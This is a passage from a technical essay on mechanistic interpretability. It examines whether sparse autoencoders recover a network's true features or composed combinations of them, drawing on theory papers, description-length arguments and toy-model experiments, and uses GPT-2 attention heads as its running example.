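Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns this into a guarantee. Fix the set of active features, then choose the directions at random. If there is no other noise, all $m$ readings are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

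$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

The number of dimensions required now grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$. For 12 active features out of 600,000, a tolerance of one half and a 1 per cent chance of failure, it is about 1,800 instead of 31,000.

This is still more than 768, but the bound is conservative. The interference in a reading is roughly normally distributed with standard deviation $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.125 for 12 features of strength 1 in 768 dimensions. A reading of one half is then four standard deviations from zero, and about 19 of the 600,000 inactive features would exceed it. With a threshold of 0.7, the expected total of false alarms and missed features is below 0.1 per input, so a single linear reading would usually identify the active features correctly.

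With 144 active features, the standard deviation is 0.43. About 74,000 inactive features would have readings above one half, and the largest false readings would be roughly twice as large as a real one, so no threshold would separate active features from inactive ones. Vompa's simulations support this kind of estimate, since the normal approximation came close to the observed failure rate as failures became rare. The simulations covered up to 24 active features out of as many as 4,096, in 64 to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials for each setting.

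The result doesn't contradict the lower bound of Garg and colleagues. Any particular dictionary may still have sets of features that it reads badly, and Vompa guarantees only that a set chosen in advance is unlikely to be one of them. The guarantee also assumes that the features' directions are independent of which features occur together, but in a trained network the two may well be related. Vompa mentions that "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, which helps a decoder find each from the other but could make "Christmas in July" harder to read. Vompa describes the connection between the theory and language models as speculative.

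If a one-pass encoder is the bottleneck, an encoder that works in several steps should recover more. Vompa tested this on Qwen3-4B, a language model, by replacing its activations with each autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much the model's prediction loss rose. All the autoencoders used at most 32 latents per input. TopK raised the loss by 0.100. Matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the latent that best fits the remaining error and subtracts it, raised the loss by 0.041. Vompa's own method, which repeatedly corrects all the coefficients together, raised it by 0.098 with four rounds, almost the same as TopK, and by 0.132 with sixteen. In CLIP, a vision model, both methods beat TopK.

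One-pass encoding does seem to give higher loss than matching pursuit in a real language model. But lower loss doesn't prove that matching pursuit found features the model uses, which is partly why Bricken and colleagues avoided stronger encoders.

### Keeping track of what belongs together

ID vectors are one solution to the binding problem, which is how to record which colour goes with which shape. Another comes from hyperdimensional computing, a family of methods for computing with long random vectors. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) gives the example of encoding "x = a" as the product $X * A$ of a vector for the variable and a vector for its value.

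If the vectors consist of +1s and −1s, one way to form the product is to multiply them coordinate by coordinate. Let $R$, $B$, $T$ and $S$ stand for red, blue, triangle and square. A red triangle with a blue square is $R*T + B*S$, which differs from $R*S + B*T$. The vector also allows one to look up the shape of the red object. Multiplying by $R$ again gives

$$R*(R*T + B*S) = T + R*B*S$$

because every coordinate of $R*R$ is 1. The leftover term is nearly perpendicular to $T$, so it acts as noise, and the answer is "triangle".

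The product $R*T$ is nearly perpendicular to both $R$ and $T$, so no weighted sum of "red" and "triangle" gets close to it. A dictionary for ten colours and ten shapes therefore needs 100 latents for the pairs, whereas 20 were enough for the sums. If a network multiplied the outputs of all twelve heads in this way, each of the trillion combinations would have its own direction. A sparse autoencoder with one latent per combination would then need a trillion latents, as Gibson objected.

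The heads can't do this themselves because their outputs add, but a later nonlinear layer conceivably could. It would need few parameters, just 120 vectors and a rule for multiplying them. In hyperdimensional computing a designer picks the multiplication rule, whereas a transformer would have to learn something like it. The example therefore shows only that such a code is possible.

### Computing conjunctions

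Conjunctions of two features are much easier to obtain. One can read them even from a plain sum, by adding the two features' readings. The total is close to 2 if both are active, 1 if one is, and 0 if neither is, so a threshold of 1.5 detects the conjunction. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works out how many dimensions this takes if the directions are random and the method must work for every pair. When $k$ is very small compared with $m$, the answer is between $2k\ln m$ and $16k\ln m$, depending on whether one may adjust the threshold and on how one counts errors. Requiring the average number of errors to vanish takes more dimensions than requiring that there are usually none, because errors tend to occur in groups. For example, one bad reading of "red" can cause errors in every pair that contains red.

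For 12 active features out of 600,000, the fuller formulas that Li and colleagues derive give roughly 1,700 to 3,000 dimensions. The formulas describe the limit of large $k$, so these figures are rough, but the vector clearly doesn't need to be astronomically large. However, this set-up uses 180 billion readers, because each pair of features has its own threshold unit.

However, different pairs of features can share neurons. A neuron that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ computes the AND of two on/off features, but this takes one neuron per pair. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two of them are active. The average output of the neurons connected to both features 1 and 2 then indicates whether both are active.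 Some of these neurons will fire because of other features, but this is rare if few features are active, and averaging keeps the error small.

With a fixed limit on active features, the number of neurons needed to compute conjunctions of all pairs of $m$ features grows only as a power of $\log m$ if each feature has its own input. If the features are in superposition in the input, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$. The $m^{2/3}$ rate in the abstract is for deep circuits. A similar construction handles conjunctions of three or more features. These rates are not very informative about networks of practical size. Shi and colleagues point out that one of the logarithmic factors, $\log_2^8 m$, is already about 25 billion for a million features.

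Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer makes every pairwise AND linearly readable even with random, untrained weights. A probe that finds "red and triangular" in a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network uses this conjunction, and they extend this caution to features found with sparse autoencoders. A dictionary with composed latents could describe combinations that are present in the activations but have no effect on the output.

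An MLP can also write only a limited number of conjunctions back into the residual stream if they are to stay readable. Twelve active features form 66 pairs. If the MLP wrote all 66 in new random directions, alongside the original 12, there would be 78 active features, and the typical interference in GPT-2 small would rise from 0.125 to 0.32. Representing every non-empty subset of the 12 would take 4,095 active features, each with interference more than twice as large as its signal.

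### Exponentially many conjunctions from finitely many parameters

A conjunction affects what a network does only if a later computation depends on it, and that dependence takes parameters. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) bounds how many bits the parameters need by counting possible lists of conjunctions. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any list of $M$ pairwise ANDs, depending on how its parameters are set. Different lists need different parameters, so there must be at least as many settings as lists. Just specifying the order of 1,000 outputs takes $\log_2(1000!)$, or about 8,500 bits. In general the parameters need on the order of $M\log M$ bits, and the paper shows that this remains true if the network may make some errors.

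For a network with a fixed number of square layers, $n$ neurons per layer and a fixed number of bits per parameter, $M$ can therefore be at most of order $n^2/\log n$. The paper's construction comes close to this limit. If the neurons only have to represent features, not compute with them, $n$ neurons can hold exponentially many. With $n = 3{,}072$, the size of an MLP layer in GPT-2 small, $n^2/\log n$ is around a million, ignoring the constant and the fact that GPT-2's layers aren't square.

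A similar count applies to the twelve heads. If a later layer made a separate yes-or-no decision for each of the trillion combinations, with no pattern to the decisions, storing them would take a trillion bits. The attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 small have about 85 million weights, or 2.7 billion bits at 32 bits each. Even if the network stored nothing else, it could hold one decision for every combination of outputs from six of the twelve heads (924 million), but not from seven (7.9 billion). Adding a head doesn't help, because it adds fewer than 200,000 weights but multiplies the number of full combinations by ten.

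So a network with finitely many parameters can't have exponentially many conjunctions that each do something unrelated to the rest. It could have a million of these, each with its own latent, but not a trillion.

The count doesn't rule out conjunctions that follow a rule. Shi and colleagues stress that Adler and Shavit's limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list in a family, and that a single specialised function can need far fewer resources. The shared neurons of Hänni and colleagues avoid the limit this way, since "all pairs" is one fixed list. Multiplying twelve vectors is also a single rule, and it gives a different result for each of the trillion combinations. If a network worked like this, the objection would be right about the number of latents, but the multiplication rule would still be a short description of the network. The latents would leave out that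 rule, just as they leave out a head's copying rule.

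## When a sparse dictionary prefers combinations to parts

At least six dictionaries can exactly reconstruct the output of a layer of twelve heads with ten directions each. They range from 120 latents, one for each part, to a trillion, one for each complete output. The choice between them therefore depends on the terms of the training objective other than reconstruction error, on the dictionary's width, and on how much the heads' outputs vary.

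### What the L1 penalty rewards

Suppose the heads' directions are perpendicular and every head writes with strength 1. With one latent per direction, each output activates twelve latents with coefficient 1, and the coefficients add up to 12. A latent for a block of $g$ heads has to reproduce a sum of $g$ perpendicular unit vectors, which has length $\sqrt g$ by Pythagoras's theorem. Since the decoder column has length 1, the coefficient must be $\sqrt g$. There are $H/g$ blocks, so the total is

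$$\frac{H}{g}\cdot\sqrt{g} = \frac{H}{\sqrt{g}}$$

Using latents for pairs lowers the L1 penalty from 12 to 8.5. Latents for blocks of four lower it to 6, and latents for complete outputs lower it to 3.5. No dictionary can go lower, because the coefficients of unit vectors must add up to at least the length of the vector they produce, which here is $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$. The L1 penalty therefore favours composed latents, which stand for a combination of features, and it is lowest when every complete output has its own latent.

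Merging parts into a single latent reduces the penalty more when the parts point in opposing directions. The sum of two unit vectors with cosine $c$ has length $\sqrt{2+2c}$. If $c = -0.5$, the penalty is 2 with separate latents and 1 with a single latent for the sum. The penalty would therefore favor a dictionary that merges the outputs of heads 10.0 and 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which partly cancel.

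TopK has no such penalty. If $k$ is at least 12, the parts reconstruct every output and merging them gains nothing. If $k$ is 6, a dictionary of parts has to leave out six heads and loses half of the output's squared length, but a dictionary of pairs still reconstructs the output exactly. So TopK starts to favor combinations when $k$ drops below the number of active parts.

### What varying strengths cost

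Now let two heads write perpendicular directions with strengths $a$ and $b$. A single latent halfway between the two directions has a best coefficient of $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, which leaves a squared error of

$$a^2 + b^2 - \frac{(a+b)^2}{2} = \frac{(a-b)^2}{2}$$

This is zero when the strengths are equal and grows quickly when they differ. If the strengths vary independently with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average error is $\sigma^2$ per pair. For blocks of $g$ heads, the average total loss is

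$$H\left(1 - \frac1g\right)\sigma^2 + \lambda\,\frac{H}{\sqrt g}$$

leaving out the small shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. With $\lambda = 0.1$, pairs have a lower loss than parts if $\sigma$ is below 0.24. Complete outputs have a lower loss than parts if $\sigma$ is below 0.28.

The second threshold is higher because the extra error levels off as blocks grow, while the penalty keeps falling. The formula never has its minimum at an intermediate block size, so without a limit on width, the best choice is either the parts or the complete outputs. Blocks of two, three or four make sense only because a dictionary with a trillion latents is infeasible.

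### Common combinations and rare features

Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that sparse autoencoders may learn composed latents, before Gibson applied the argument to heads. Till imagined a layer with three features, of which 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while 3 is rare. An autoencoder with three latents could learn one for each feature, but it might instead learn "1 alone", "2 alone" and "1 and 2 together", and ignore feature 3.

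A one-pass encoder can compute these alternatives. If features 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the three units are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

Each of the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) activates exactly one of them. Without the negative weights, the single-feature units would also fire on (1, 1), and the code would be no sparser.

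Whether the trade lowers the average loss depends on how often features 1 and 2 occur together and how often feature 3 occurs. At strength 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the combined latent lowers the loss by about 0.056 whenever features 1 and 2 occur together. Leaving out feature 3 raises the loss by about 0.90 whenever it occurs. The combination therefore has to be at least 16 times as common as feature 3. At $\lambda = 0.2$, eight times is enough.

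In the example with ten equally likely outputs per head, a given pair of outputs occurs on 1 per cent of inputs and a given part on 10 per cent, so dropping a part to make room for a pair would make the dictionary worse. Till's problem is more likely to affect copying heads, because some words are thousands of times as common as others. A pair of common outputs can easily be more than 16 times as frequent as a rare name.

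A wider dictionary would have room for feature 3, but Till doubts that width alone solves the problem. If features 1 and 2 occur in varying proportions, the extra latents can end up representing combinations of the two in different ratios. Even with enough latents for everything, a researcher would still have to pick out the real features from many near-duplicates.

Till uses this to explain feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a small dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose in their dictionary of 512. In their dictionary of 16,384, they found one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the model has many closely related features, which small dictionaries summarise. Till suggests instead that the model has separate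 features for "the" and for each subject, and that wider dictionaries just learn more combinations of them.

Till's explanation also accounts for why such latents cluster. If "the", "mathematics" and "physics" are perpendicular, the latents "the in mathematics" and "the in physics" have a cosine similarity of ½ because they share one of two parts. A commenter measured the latents of an autoencoder for GPT-2 small and found them much less perpendicular than random directions. But this would also happen if the model itself stored related features in similar directions, so the clustering alone isn't enough to tell whether Till's explanation is right.

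Till proposed adding a penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder columns. If the real features are nearly perpendicular, the penalty should hardly affect reconstruction. Another commenter tried this with 8,192 latents on a one-layer model, and the reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828 at nearly the same L0. The small drop is encouraging, but the commenter did only one quick run and didn't check whether the new latents were parts. *MetaSAEs* (2026) starts from the same problem, that the usual objective doesn't directly penalize latents that blend several features.

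One reply to Till was that too much splitting is less harmful than too little. Complete splitting would take exponentially many latents, but a researcher can still trace a circuit if the dictionary has split some features into smaller pieces. That seems reasonable for features split into a few pieces, but it doesn't help with rare features that the dictionary leaves out.

### The shortest description

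Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, replace sparsity with description length. They imagine one person sending activations to another who has the decoder. For each activation, the sender has to name the active latents and give their strengths. If a strength takes $B$ bits and the dictionary has $D$ latents, the message takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

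bits. For an autoencoder on GPT-2 small with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 coordinates directly at the same precision takes 5,376, though that would be lossless and the autoencoder captures only 93 per cent of the variance.

They also consider a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. They calculate that it needs 13,993 bits, but this appears to be a mistake, because they multiply the 7 bits for the strength by the 1,999 bits for identifying the latent. The formula adds them, which gives 2,006 bits. The ordinary autoencoder still needs fewer bits, but the margin is much smaller.

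For the twelve heads, suppose the strengths are fixed, so the sender has to transmit only the choices. There are $10^{12}$ combinations, so naming one takes about 40 bits. The block size makes no difference, because there are $H/g$ blocks with $K^g$ options each:

$$\frac{H}{g}\,\log_2 K^g = H\log_2 K \approx 40$$

The dictionary that the receiver has to store grows exponentially. The last column of the table shows its size, at 7 bits per number, divided by 8 billion activations, the size of Bricken and colleagues' training set.

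| Heads per latent | Bits if the code uses the rule of one choice per block | Bits if it codes every latent separately | Dictionary storage, bits per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 56 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 40 | 48 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 40 | 46 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 40 | 44 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 40 | 43 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 40 | 41 | 672,000 |

Description length clearly rules out the dictionary of complete outputs. It is much less decisive about the others, because with this much data even two million latents add only 1.3 bits per activation. (Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out storage altogether, on the grounds that it doesn't grow with the data.)

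The coding method then matters more than the storage. Ayonrinde and colleagues add up the cost of each latent separately, which wastes no bits if the latents are independent. But only one of the ten latents for a head can be active at a time, and a code that ignores this spends extra bits on every head. Composed latents avoid some of that waste, so blocks of four and six give the shortest total, about 44 bits. A code that accounts for each head making exactly one choice slightly favours the parts.

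The criterion works better for features that can each be on or off. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare a dictionary with the features $A$ and $B$ to one with "$A$ only", "$B$ only" and "both". The second always has a lower L0 if the features ever occur together, but it doesn't always give a shorter description. Suppose each feature is present on 10 per cent of inputs. If they are independent, they occur together on 1 per cent of inputs, and the first dictionary takes 0.938 bits while the second takes 0.954. If they are modestly correlated and occur together on 3 per cent of inputs, the first still takes 0.938 bits but the second takes only 0.926.

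Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest autoencoders learned latents that looked like whole digits, and the narrowest learned small fragments. The shortest description came from latents that looked like pen strokes, the kind of reusable part one would want, since many digits share them. But pen strokes are parts of the images, and the test involved no network whose own features the latents could be checked against.

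### Structure that the network may not use

Bushnaq illustrates the gap between data and network with a model that draws animals. The first thirty layers convert a request such as "draw me a giraffe" into fifty numbers for properties like size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers use these numbers to draw, and nothing in them is specific to giraffes. Bushnaq expects an autoencoder trained on the later layers to learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a wider one to add "fat giraffe".

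The L1 penalty makes this plausible. If all fifty properties are active at strength 1 in perpendicular directions, they add 50 to the penalty as separate latents, while a single latent for the whole animal adds about 7. But the animal latents would misrepresent how the network draws, because setting the fifty numbers to suitable values would make it draw a unicorn even if its training data contained none.

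This example differs from Bushnaq's other one, in which some circuits read the "elephant" direction. Here the species is a pattern in the requests that the drawing layers don't use.

One reply was that a language model has many tasks besides drawing animals, and the dictionary has to cover all of them. Fifty latents for properties take up much less room than a thousand for species, so limited width favours properties over combinations. This helps only if space is short, so researchers who keep widening their dictionaries remove the pressure that favours parts.

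Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argue the general case in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in a layer, from features of the model, which its later computations use. Decomposing one layer in isolation finds features of the activations, and they see no reason to expect these to match the features of the model. A commenter gave the example of a layer that rotates data lying on a complicated curve in a plane. An autoencoder would divide the curve into many latents, although the layer applies the same rotation to every point.

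They don't claim that autoencoders always learn combinations. In the discussion of the post, they imagine two groups of nine features with three active in each. A dictionary of 81 pairs would have nine active latents, one for each pair of active features across the two groups, while a dictionary of 18 parts would have six. They conclude that a well-tuned autoencoder would learn the parts.

Whether the dictionary prefers pairs or parts depends on the sparsity penalty. With six perpendicular features at strength 1, the parts have an L1 penalty of 6. The nine pairs can produce the same sum at a third of full strength each, for an L1 penalty of $9 \times \sqrt2/3$, or about 4.2. Counting active latents therefore favours the six parts over the nine pairs, while the L1 penalty favours the pairs. Three of the pairs, chosen so that each feature appears once, also give the exact sum, so using all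 nine isn't the sparsest option. A one-pass encoder would have trouble picking out those three because all nine pairs match the input equally well.

Chughtai and Bushnaq's main claim, which doesn't depend on this example, is that one layer's activations can't show whether the model uses parts or combinations, because nothing forces the model to use whichever has the lower L0. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive, which is why the title says "may be".

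A commenter objected that composed latents lose very little, because if a dictionary has "red square" and "red circle", adding their effects on later features gives the effect of "red". The reply was that the same defence would work for raw neurons, which also contain all the information, and that reassembling the pieces is the whole purpose of a decomposition.

Reassembly gets harder as the combinations get larger. To recover one head's direction in the 12-by-10 example, a researcher would have to group 10 latents in a dictionary of pairs, 1,000 in a dictionary of blocks of four, and 100 billion in a dictionary of complete outputs. The objection is fair for pairs but not for much larger blocks.

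The sums also have to predict what the network does. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that a linear decoder doesn't guarantee this, because later layers can make latents' effects reinforce or suppress each other. It proposes removing groups of latents and comparing the joint effect with the sum of their individual effects. This tests whether a dictionary's entries act separately in the network, which neither L0 nor description length can measure.

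### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), who also worked on linear accessibility, are more hopeful. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they assume that the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true and work out what sparse dictionaries would then recover.

Their postulate is that every activation equals $A\,z(x)$. The matrix $A$ has $M$ columns of unit length, which they call atoms, and $z(x)$ gives their strengths. The strengths are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero. In addition, there must be a fixed $\gamma > 0$ such that

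$$\lVert A v\rVert \ge \gamma\,\lVert v\rVert$$

for every list $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. This stability condition ensures that two different sets of strengths never give the same activation, since the difference between two lists with $K$ entries has at most $2K$.

Theorem 1 concerns dictionaries that reconstruct everything exactly. It requires the strengths to be "rich", meaning that for every set of $K$ atoms, no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the strengths that occur. Under this condition, Peng and colleagues prove that no exact dictionary, however wide, can have an L0 limit below $K$. An exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them, and the only exact dictionary with $M$ latents and a limit of $K$ is the atoms themselves.

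The limit on L0 exists because a finite dictionary has only finitely many ways to choose $k$ latents, and each choice covers at most $k$ dimensions. If $k$ is less than $K$, these choices together can't cover a $K$-dimensional region.

Real dictionaries have reconstruction errors and may be too small for all the atoms, which is the subject of Theorem 2. It considers stable dictionaries of width $m$ that use at most $K$ latents and come within a constant factor of the lowest possible squared error. Every atom must sometimes occur without any given other atom, and the strengths of the active atoms must vary over the whole range from 0 to 1. If $p_i$ is the fraction of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, the dictionary recovers it whenever

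$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where the atoms are in order of frequency and the sum covers those beyond the $m$ most frequent. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. Wider dictionaries leave a smaller sum on the right, so they should recover more and more atoms and keep those they already had.

The guarantee can be weak. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, it covers a number of atoms proportional to $\sqrt m$, or about 360 for 131,072 latents, ignoring the constant. If they fall as $1/i$, roughly like word frequencies, it may cover none. Peng and colleagues recover a much larger share of atoms in simulations and suspect that the bound is loose.

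Theorem 3 extends the result to hierarchies, where one atom occurs only with another, as "dog" might occur only with "pet". An L1 penalty is especially likely to favor composed latents in this case. A dictionary with "pet, but not a dog" and "pet and dog" needs no more latents than one with "pet" and "dog", and it activates one fewer when there is a dog. *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls this outcome absorption and reproduces it in a toy model.

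Peng and colleagues consider families with one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. They prove that if the family is common enough, a large enough dictionary has separate latents that fire with the parent and with each child. The latents' directions may differ from the atoms, because subtracting some of the parent's direction from a child's and raising the parent's coefficient to compensate changes neither which latents fire nor the reconstruction.

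This doesn't contradict the L1 calculation, because the theorem has no L1 penalty. It allows the dictionary $K$ active latents on every input, with no benefit from using fewer. Peng and colleagues describe what should happen when fewer latents are available. With one latent for "pet", "dog" and "cat", the best direction is a mixture that fires for all three. With two, the dictionary learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general "pet" latent disappears. With three, the general latent can return. They call these mixtures molecules and test the predicted sequence on embedding models.

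### Do attention heads satisfy the conditions?

The 12-by-10 example fails the richness condition in two ways. First, most sets of twelve of the 120 directions never occur, because only $10^{12}$ of the roughly $10^{16}$ possible sets contain one direction from each head. Second, because the strengths are fixed, each set that does occur gives a single point rather than points that vary along all twelve directions. So a dictionary of pairs can be exact with an L0 of 6 without contradicting Theorem 1.

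Letting the strengths vary continuously and independently fixes the more important failure. If even one set of twelve outputs varies freely, no finite dictionary can be exact with an L0 below 12. The missing sets do not matter here. If the 120 directions are linearly independent, any exact dictionary needs at least 120 latents, because the outputs span 120 dimensions. The parts also form the only exact dictionary with 120 latents and an L0 of 12, because for each direction, there are two permitted outputs that share only that direction.

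So the objection's exponential dictionary is exact only if the ratios between the heads' strengths take finitely many values. If the strengths vary freely, no number of composed latents could bring L0 below 12 without error.

But the error can be small. If the strengths have mean 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, pairs leave about 2 per cent of the variance unexplained, and complete outputs leave about 4 per cent. The GPT-2 autoencoder in Ayonrinde and colleagues' calculation left 7 per cent unexplained. A researcher who accepts that much error can't rely on Theorem 1 to rule out combinations.

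Theorem 2 allows for errors, and one choice per head doesn't violate its conditions, because two outputs of the same head never occur together and outputs of different heads occur apart 90 per cent of the time. Fixed strengths violate the conditions, as do strengths that cluster tightly around 1, because the theorem requires strengths to cover the whole range.

Even when the strengths vary enough, the theorem gives little practical assurance for this example. All 120 directions are equally common, so if the dictionary is one latent too small, the sum on the right already equals $p_i$, and the constant $C$ is greater than 1. Following the constants through the proof for $K = 12$ gives $C$ above $10^{400}$. This reflects the method of proof more than the behaviour of autoencoders, but the formal guarantee still applies only when almost nothing is missing.

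The stability condition also removes the main competitors. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be outputs of one head and $b_1$ and $b_2$ outputs of another. The four pairs satisfy

$$(a_1 + b_1) + (a_2 + b_2) - (a_1 + b_2) - (a_2 + b_1) = 0$$

so a dictionary that contains all four is not stable, and the theorem never compares it with the parts. Ordinary training doesn't impose this condition. Nothing prevents an autoencoder from learning all four pairs.

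Theorems 2 and 3 also depend on choosing the right $K$. Peng and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's large dictionaries have too low an L0, which would explain why they contain clusters of similar directions. The GPT-2 autoencoder with an L0 of 65 may have the same problem. It describes the residual stream at layer 8, after eight layers with a total of 96 heads have written to it. If more than 65 of those heads write something distinct on a typical input, a dictionary of any width can't give each contribution its own latent.

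## Experiments in which the ingredients are known

Nobody has a list of GPT-2's real features, so researchers can't check a dictionary against them. They can, however, build activations from features they choose themselves. They decide how often each feature occurs, add up the vectors, train an autoencoder on the sums, and compare its latents with the original features. This also tests whether training reaches the dictionary with the lowest loss, which has been an assumption in the calculations so far.

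### Two colours and two shapes

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tests Till's argument about common combinations on the smallest possible case. The data have two sets of two features, which can be pictured as red or blue and triangle or square. Every input contains one feature from each set, all four combinations are equally likely, and each feature has a strength between 0 and 1. A small network compresses these four numbers to two and then reconstructs them. It learns to put red and blue at opposite ends of one axis, which works because they never occur together, and triangle and square at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis.

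Anders and colleagues then trained autoencoders with four latents on the two-dimensional activations. They tried five L1 penalty weights, from 0.01 to 1, with each of five learning rates. In one version of the data, colour and shape always had the same strength, and nearly all the latents mixed a colour with a shape. This isn't much of a failure, because the activations lie on the diagonals between the axes, and Anders and colleagues concede that colour-shape pairs are probably the more natural description.

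The more interesting version drew the two strengths independently, so the activations filled a square. The autoencoders learned the pairs even more cleanly, at almost every setting. A few runs with a high learning rate and a weak penalty found original features, but other runs with the same settings reached a lower loss by learning pairs.

At first sight this contradicts the earlier calculation, in which varying strengths counted against combinations because a latent for a pair fixes the ratio of its parts. The difference is that triangle and square are opposites here. Adding "red triangle" to "red square" leaves only red, since the shapes cancel. The four diagonal latents can therefore reproduce any colour strength $a$ and shape strength $b$ exactly. Their coefficients add up to

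$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2} + \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,\max(a,b)$$

while the original features need $a+b$. For independent strengths, the averages are 0.94 and 1. The pairs have the same reconstruction error and the same L0, but their L1 penalty is 6 per cent lower.

Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75 per cent of the inputs contained only a colour or only a shape. More autoencoders found the original features, but not reliably, and neither the penalty nor the learning rate had a consistent effect. The L1 penalty probably doesn't explain the failures this time. A single feature of strength $a$ incurs a penalty of $a$ with its own latent and $\sqrt2\,a$ with the diagonals. If the small network arranges its features as before, the average penalty is 0.63 for the original features and 0.77 for the pairs, so the objective favoured the original features even though training often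 failed to find them.

Till's proposed remedy, a penalty on the similarity of decoder columns, didn't help either. The average of the plain cosines is the same for both solutions, because the four diagonals are the four axes turned by 45 degrees. Penalizing the average of the absolute cosines sometimes made latents collapse onto the same direction. To move from there to an unused direction, a latent has to pass through a position 45 or 135 degrees from each of the other three. Its absolute cosines with them then total about 2.1, up from 1, so the penalty keeps it from moving.

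The experiment corresponds to an attention layer with two heads that each write one of two opposite vectors. It shows that independent strengths don't guarantee a dictionary of parts, but the result depends on the opposite vectors cancelling. If a head's possible outputs are perpendicular instead, no sum of pairs with positive coefficients isolates one head's output, and varying strengths again put a dictionary of pairs at a disadvantage. The case is also unusual in having as many pairs as parts. With ten outputs per head, there would be 100 pairs and only 20 parts. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to find the original features in larger sets, except perhaps when two features nearly always occur together, but they left this for later work.

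### Too few active latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) gave their toy dictionaries exactly as many latents as there were features and varied only L0. These dictionaries have no spare latents for combinations of features, so any mixing has to occur within the latents for individual features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest test has five perpendicular features, each active on 40 per cent of inputs, so two are active on average. One feature, A, tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. With an L0 of 2, a BatchTopK autoencoder recovered all five. They then started another autoencoder from the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it fixes L0 only on average. Training moved it away from the correct dictionary. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of A but none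 of one another. When A tended not to occur with the other features, those latents picked up a negative amount of A.

This happens because a latent that fires can partly make up for one that the limit has switched off. Suppose A is present on 60 per cent of the inputs that contain feature B and on 27 per cent of those that don't, and the autoencoder has to leave A out. The squared error is lowest when the fixed offset supplies 0.27 of A on every input and B's latent adds another 0.33 whenever it fires, so B's vector ends up containing a third of A. If A is rarer when B is present, that share is negative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error.

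They repeated the test with 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and 11 features active on average. An L0 of 11 recovered every feature. An L0 of 18 mixed some features but left many latents correct, while an L0 of 5 damaged every latent, especially those for common features. At that L0, the damaged dictionary had a squared error of 2.73 and the correct dictionary had 4.88, so the standard practice of comparing dictionaries by their reconstruction at a fixed L0 would favor the damaged one.

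The damage can also persist after L0 is raised. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training with an L0 of 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong, whereas the autoencoder still learned the right features when they began at 20 and lowered it to 11.

The right L0 for a real model is unknown, so the researchers looked for a measurable sign that L0 is wrong. Latents that share ingredients point in more similar directions, and in the toy models the average absolute cosine between decoder columns was lowest at the true L0. They then trained dictionaries with 32,768 latents on two language models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. In both, the average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The latents also performed best near that L0 on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. Many public dictionaries have a lower L0, below 100.

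The figure of 200 is only a rough guide. In one layer of Gemma the curve is nearly flat over a wide range, so it is more useful for ruling out low values than for finding the best one. There may be no single right value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents in Gemma seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. JumpReLU autoencoders, in which each latent has its own learned threshold for firing, handled a high L0 better than BatchTopK autoencoders.

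These results suggest that, in the twelve-head example, a dictionary whose L0 is below the number of active parts may not learn the many combination latents that the objection predicts. If it has no room for them, it can keep the same number of latents and make each one slightly wrong. This could happen even if the heads are independent of one another. Each head writes only one of its ten vectors at a time, so its outputs are negatively correlated, and a latent for one output could pick up small negative amounts of the others. The toy models don't show how many parts are active in a real attention layer, though, and the figure of 200 comes from the residual stream, which contains much more than the output of one layer's heads.

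### Combinations missing from training

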